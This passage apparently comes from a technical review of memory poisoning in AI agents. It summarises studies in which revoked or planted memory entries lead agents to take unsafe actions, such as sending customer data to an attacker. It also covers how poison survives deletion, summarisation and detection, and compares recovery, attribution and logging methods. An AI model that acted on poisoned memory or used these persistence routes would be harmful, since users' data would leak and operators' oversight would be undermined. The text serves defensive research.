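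Nobody attacked the memory in these tests. In eight of the nine scenarios, an old company policy permits something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside vendors, and a newer policy forbids it. In one setup, Shen and colleagues wrote both policies into the memory themselves, with the old one already marked as revoked. In the other, they supplied plain text about the change and left the software to mark the old policy as revoked. An agent then searched the memory with an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Nine models made each choice ten times.

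| System | What happened to an old policy already marked as revoked | Scenarios in which the system marked the old policy itself |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Searches returned it | 4 of 9 |
| Zep | Not tested | 6 of 9, but searches don't reveal the mark |
| Mem0 | Searches hid it by default | 0 of 9 |
| LangMem | The system deleted it | 0 of 9 |
| Cognee | The system deleted it | 0 of 9 |

In Graphiti, the marked policy ranked above its replacement in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in 358 of 810 trials (44.2%). With Mem0, agents took the unsafe action in 42.1% of trials when Shen and colleagues switched off its default filter, and in none when the filter was on. Their headline figure of 43.1% therefore combines results from Graphiti's default with results from a Mem0 setting that users would have to choose.

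Excluding revoked records from searches cut the rate of unsafe actions to zero in both systems. Telling the models to disregard superseded facts cut it only to 37.2%, because the retrieved text didn't show which policy was superseded. Rates for individual scenarios ranged from 0% to 94%, so the averages depend heavily on which scenarios the researchers wrote.

The old policy would pass a signature check and have a correct origin label, so each time the software reads an entry, it needs to check separately whether the entry is still in force.

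Even that check can miss conclusions an agent drew from a revoked entry. In a further test on Graphiti, Shen and colleagues used runs in which an agent had acted on the old policy and saved its decision to memory. When they wrote the decisions as explicit records, Graphiti kept all 356 as current. Agents on later, related tasks then took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs, even though the filter still hid the old policy. When the decisions went through Graphiti's normal intake, only 22 of 358 remained as active records, and 19 of those 22 runs led to an unsafe action on the next task.

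A second agent provided little protection when it consulted the same memory. After one agent had acted unsafely, a reviewer chose the unsafe action in 341 of 354 runs. The reviewer never saw the first agent's proposal but could retrieve both the old policy and the saved decision. Without a saved decision, the reviewer still chose the unsafe action in 294 of 360 such runs. Some of this agreement probably reflects the models' consistency, since most made the same choice in all ten trials of a scenario. Filtering every agent's searches stopped all the unsafe actions.

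For systems without usable marks, Shen and colleagues built a guard that compares retrieved records and, when two conflict, withholds the older one. It caught only 4 of the 14 revoked records that Zep returned. In the plain-text tests, it also withheld 22 of 132 current records.

### Cleaning up the backup note

The backup note could leave a trail like this:

```
stranger's page --> agent's note --> backup routine --> "list sent as usual"

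^
user: "run backups at 2 a.m." ------------+
```

The agent based the note on the page. Consolidation merged the note and the user's preference into a backup routine. After following the routine once, the agent recorded that it had sent the list as usual.

Deleting the stored page leaves the other entries in place. Searching for the attacker's address would find the note and the routine, but not the last entry, which doesn't contain the address. A log of writes would show when the agent created each entry, but the agent may have saved dozens of harmless entries in the same period. Lineage connects the four entries, so the operator can remove the page, the note and the last entry, then rebuild the routine from the user's preference alone.

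Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, measured the first of these failures with invented secrets. They stored a secret, let the software include it in a summary, and deleted the original record. A single question then recovered the secret from Qwen2.5-7B in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of 200 cases with unfamiliar templates and names. Agents that had never received the secret never produced it. The result is unsurprising because the summary was a word-for-word copy, but it shows that deleting a record can leave its contents in memory.

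In a harder version, no complete copy of the secret remained, so a search for the exact secret would have found nothing to delete. Three separate records held its parts, and the memory also contained the rule for joining them. Three models reconstructed the secret in 62% to 99% of cases.

Saleh and colleagues then deleted every summary whose recorded sources included the original and rebuilt each one from the surviving records, and recovery fell to zero. They call this an idealised upper bound because their benchmark recorded every source perfectly. In the backup example, one missing link, such as the one between the page and the note, would leave the rest of the chain in memory.

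### What each method loses

Operators have three main ways to clean up a poisoned memory.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion by source | A correct source for each entry, and its lineage | Entries with missing or false sources | Sound facts from the same source |
| Rollback to a checkpoint | A genuine copy from before the first poisoned write | Poison older than the copy | Everything the agent has learned since |
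| Rebuilding from trusted records | The original records, with a way to tell which to trust | Falsehoods in records the operator trusts | Facts that came only from excluded sources |

Rollback is simple, but it works poorly against memory poisoning because the poison may lie dormant. If the agent saved the backup note six weeks ago, a safe checkpoint is at least six weeks old. Rebuilding keeps more of the memory, but a model has to rewrite the summaries and may introduce new mistakes. Rebuilding worked well in the permission-record experiments of Cerruti and colleagues. *Selective revocation and replay post compromise recovery of explicit persisted state* combines deletion with rebuilding. The operator must first identify the suspicious original entries, because the method doesn't detect them. The software then revokes those entries and replays the rest.

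Munirathinam compared seven recovery procedures on PurgeBench, his own benchmark, which plants 30 hostile entries in a memory store. The score combines three measures:

score = harmonic mean( poison removed, useful memory kept ) × resistance to re-emergence

Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source did best, at 0.64. Running OWASP's content detectors over the store scored 0.036, because the planted entries were plausible statements.

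Deletion by source removed four of the five types of poison, including laundered entries, which must still have carried an untrusted source. If the software had labelled them as the agent's own trusted notes, this method would have left them in place. The fifth type hid a hostile instruction inside a legitimate memory from a trusted source. No automatic procedure removed it without also destroying the useful memory, so Munirathinam's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), which proposes a repair method built into the agent, also identifies this mixing of hostile and useful content as a main obstacle.

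### Asking the agent to repair itself

Deleting poisoned entries works well once someone knows exactly which ones they are. When Gao and colleagues deleted the known poison from the store and reran retrieval, more than 90% of the poisoned responses became clean at each of three difficulty levels. *MemSecBench*, from July 2026, tests the harder case where the agent has to find the poison itself.

The benchmark's 310 cases cover programming and science, daily life, and office work. In each case, hostile content reaches the agent during a normal task, and the benchmark checks whether the content persists in memory. It then makes two copies of the poisoned memory and gives each to a separate agent. One agent gets a later task that might trigger the poison. The other is asked to do a general security check, with no mention of the poison. It is told to compare its memory with authoritative files,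 correct only what is confirmed to be unsafe, and preserve everything else.

The researchers ran every case on 24 combinations of agent, model and memory software. On average, the poison persisted in 84.2% of cases, and the complete attack succeeded in 50.3%. The security check had these results in the poisoned cases:

| Outcome | Share of poisoned cases |
|---|---|
| Poison removed, all required sound memories kept | 56.1% |
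| Poison removed, at least one sound memory lost | 30.2% |
| Poison still present, sound memories kept | 6.4% |
| Poison still present, at least one sound memory lost | 7.3% |

An operator who checked only for the poison would count 86.3% of the repairs as successful. In about a third of those, the agent had also lost something it needed.

The repair rate depended heavily on the agent. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, OpenClaw repaired 93% of poisoned cases and Hermes 24%. Smaller differences deserve less weight, because the researchers ran each case once per combination and a language model judged most of the results. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with two human annotators on 91% and 92% of 500 sampled labels, but it was also one of the three models under test.

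These repairs relied on authoritative files in the agent's workspace. For the backup note, such a file might list approved recipients of customer data. Without that file, the agent would have only the note as evidence.

### Blaming the model

Clean-up can't start until someone suspects the memory. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) argue that investigators will tend to blame the model, retrain it and leave the poison in place, a problem they call the Misattribution Gap. In their tests, three agents prepared reports from a shared document store. A planted document, written like a compliance policy, led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that the real rules prohibited.

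The researchers adapted three methods from Who&When, a project on finding which agent in a team caused a failure and at what step, and applied them to 64 documented failures. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified every case as ambiguous. The paper's summary presents the first result as that of "the attribution system". No human investigators took part, so the experiment doesn't show how often real organisations would mistakenly blame the model. The paper also cites Microsoft's 31 companies as organisations caught in a cycle of misdiagnosis, but those companies were the ones planting recommendations.

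Ahad and colleagues offer a proof that auditing the model can't distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model. The proof assumes that nothing in the logs separates the planted document from harmless filler, although the logs described in the paper include the text each agent retrieved. It also leaves out the simple test of running the model with an empty memory, where a misaligned model would still misbehave and a sound one would not. Investigators could also look at the agents' reasoning, because the agents cited the planted document there as an authority in 59 of 65 cases.

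The paper's more useful contribution is a removal test. The software removes one entry at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the task several times. If the harm stops, the removed entry is the likely cause. The test identified the planted entry in 21 of 25 attack scenarios. The paper reports 87.5% (21 of 24) because it excludes one scenario in which the harm didn't recur. The test raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 20%. The 25 attack scenarios came from only eight planted entries. The researchers needed six rounds before the results met all their criteria, and they changed the number of trials and replaced an entry between rounds.

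Removing a single entry fails when several entries are each enough to cause the harm. In the backup example, the note and the merged routine both contain the attacker's address, so removing only one does not prevent the harm. If the software tracked lineage, it could remove the page and everything derived from it.

### Detecting poison from tool calls

The removal test needs a list of the memories the agent used. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, shows that a log of tool calls may not contain one. If the agent must call a search tool to read its memory, the log records a retrieval before the harmful email. This pattern appeared in all 289 successful attacks in Leong's control tests, across 87 scenario configurations. If the surrounding software inserts memories automatically, the log records only the email. In a version of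 the MINJA attack on GPT-4.1, the pattern appeared in all 80 successful attacks with a search tool and in none of the 141 with automatic insertion.

OpenClaw's memory searches would therefore leave a record that Hermes's automatic snapshot would not. The software could fix this by logging each automatic insertion too, and standards for monitoring agents already define a record type for such insertions.

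Leong first recommended using the pattern to detect attacks but withdrew that advice in the current version of the paper. Normal work often follows the same pattern of retrieving before sending, as when an agent looks up a colleague's address and then sends an email. In 4,160 trials on 13 models, the pattern produced false alarms in 25% to 58% of harmless sessions. If 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4 in 100 alarms would be real. A version that also checked the recipient still flagged 45% of legitimate external email. The pattern is much more useful after an incident, when an investigator already knows which email was harmful and needs to find out what the agent retrieved before sending it.

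### When a log has to be tamper-evident

Investigators can answer most of these questions from an ordinary log, as long as nobody has altered it. If a web page caused the agent to write the backup note, the attacker never had access to the log, so cryptography adds little to the investigation.

Tamper evidence matters when someone could have changed the records. An intruder in the database could delete the link between the stranger's page and the note, and a clean-up that followed lineage would then miss the note. A log with outside checkpoints would expose the deletion, or an operator's attempt to hide the leak, provided the log covers the lineage records as well as the entries. An operator can also use the log to confirm that a backup matches what the memory contained on a certain date, and should do so before rolling back to it.

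The memory log should record retrievals and deletions as well as writes. Otherwise an investigator can establish when the agent saved a poisoned note but not which actions the note influenced.

### Erasing personal data from an append-only record

Investigators want a history that nobody can delete, but people can sometimes legally require that their personal data be erased, for example under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to *Always-On Agents*, an immutable ledger gives the best audit trail but makes deletion impossible. Recording which memories were derived from which would let a deletion reach every copy, but summarising often destroys those links.

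By default, Munirathinam's format marks a deleted entry as hidden and keeps it for audits. It also offers a "hard delete" that removes the entry for GDPR requests. The results from Graphiti show the risk of the default, since a marked entry stays hidden only if every search excludes it.

A better design logs hashes and keeps the text, including any personal data, in an ordinary store where the operator can delete it. But a plain hash of a phone number offers little privacy, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Including a secret random value in the hash prevents this if the operator deletes that value along with the text. MemLineage's hashed log entries reveal nothing useful about a deleted note, but the tombstone that records the deletion could repeat personal data in its stated reason. Whether the remaining hashes and IDs count as personal data is a legal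 question.

Erasure also has to reach summaries and other copies, so it needs the same lineage records as a clean-up after poisoning. *Deployment time memorization foundation model agents* proposes a score that measures what remains in each layer of memory after a deletion. Saleh and colleagues keep a keyed fingerprint of a deleted secret and reject exact matches to stop the agent from saving it again. This blocks the original wording but not a paraphrase, and it requires the operator to keep something computed from the data it promised to erase.

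Good engineering cannot remove all of the conflict. Once the operator has erased a customer's messages, nobody can rebuild a damaged summary from them or check whether they contained the attacker's text. The log can still prove that the messages existed and when the operator deleted them.
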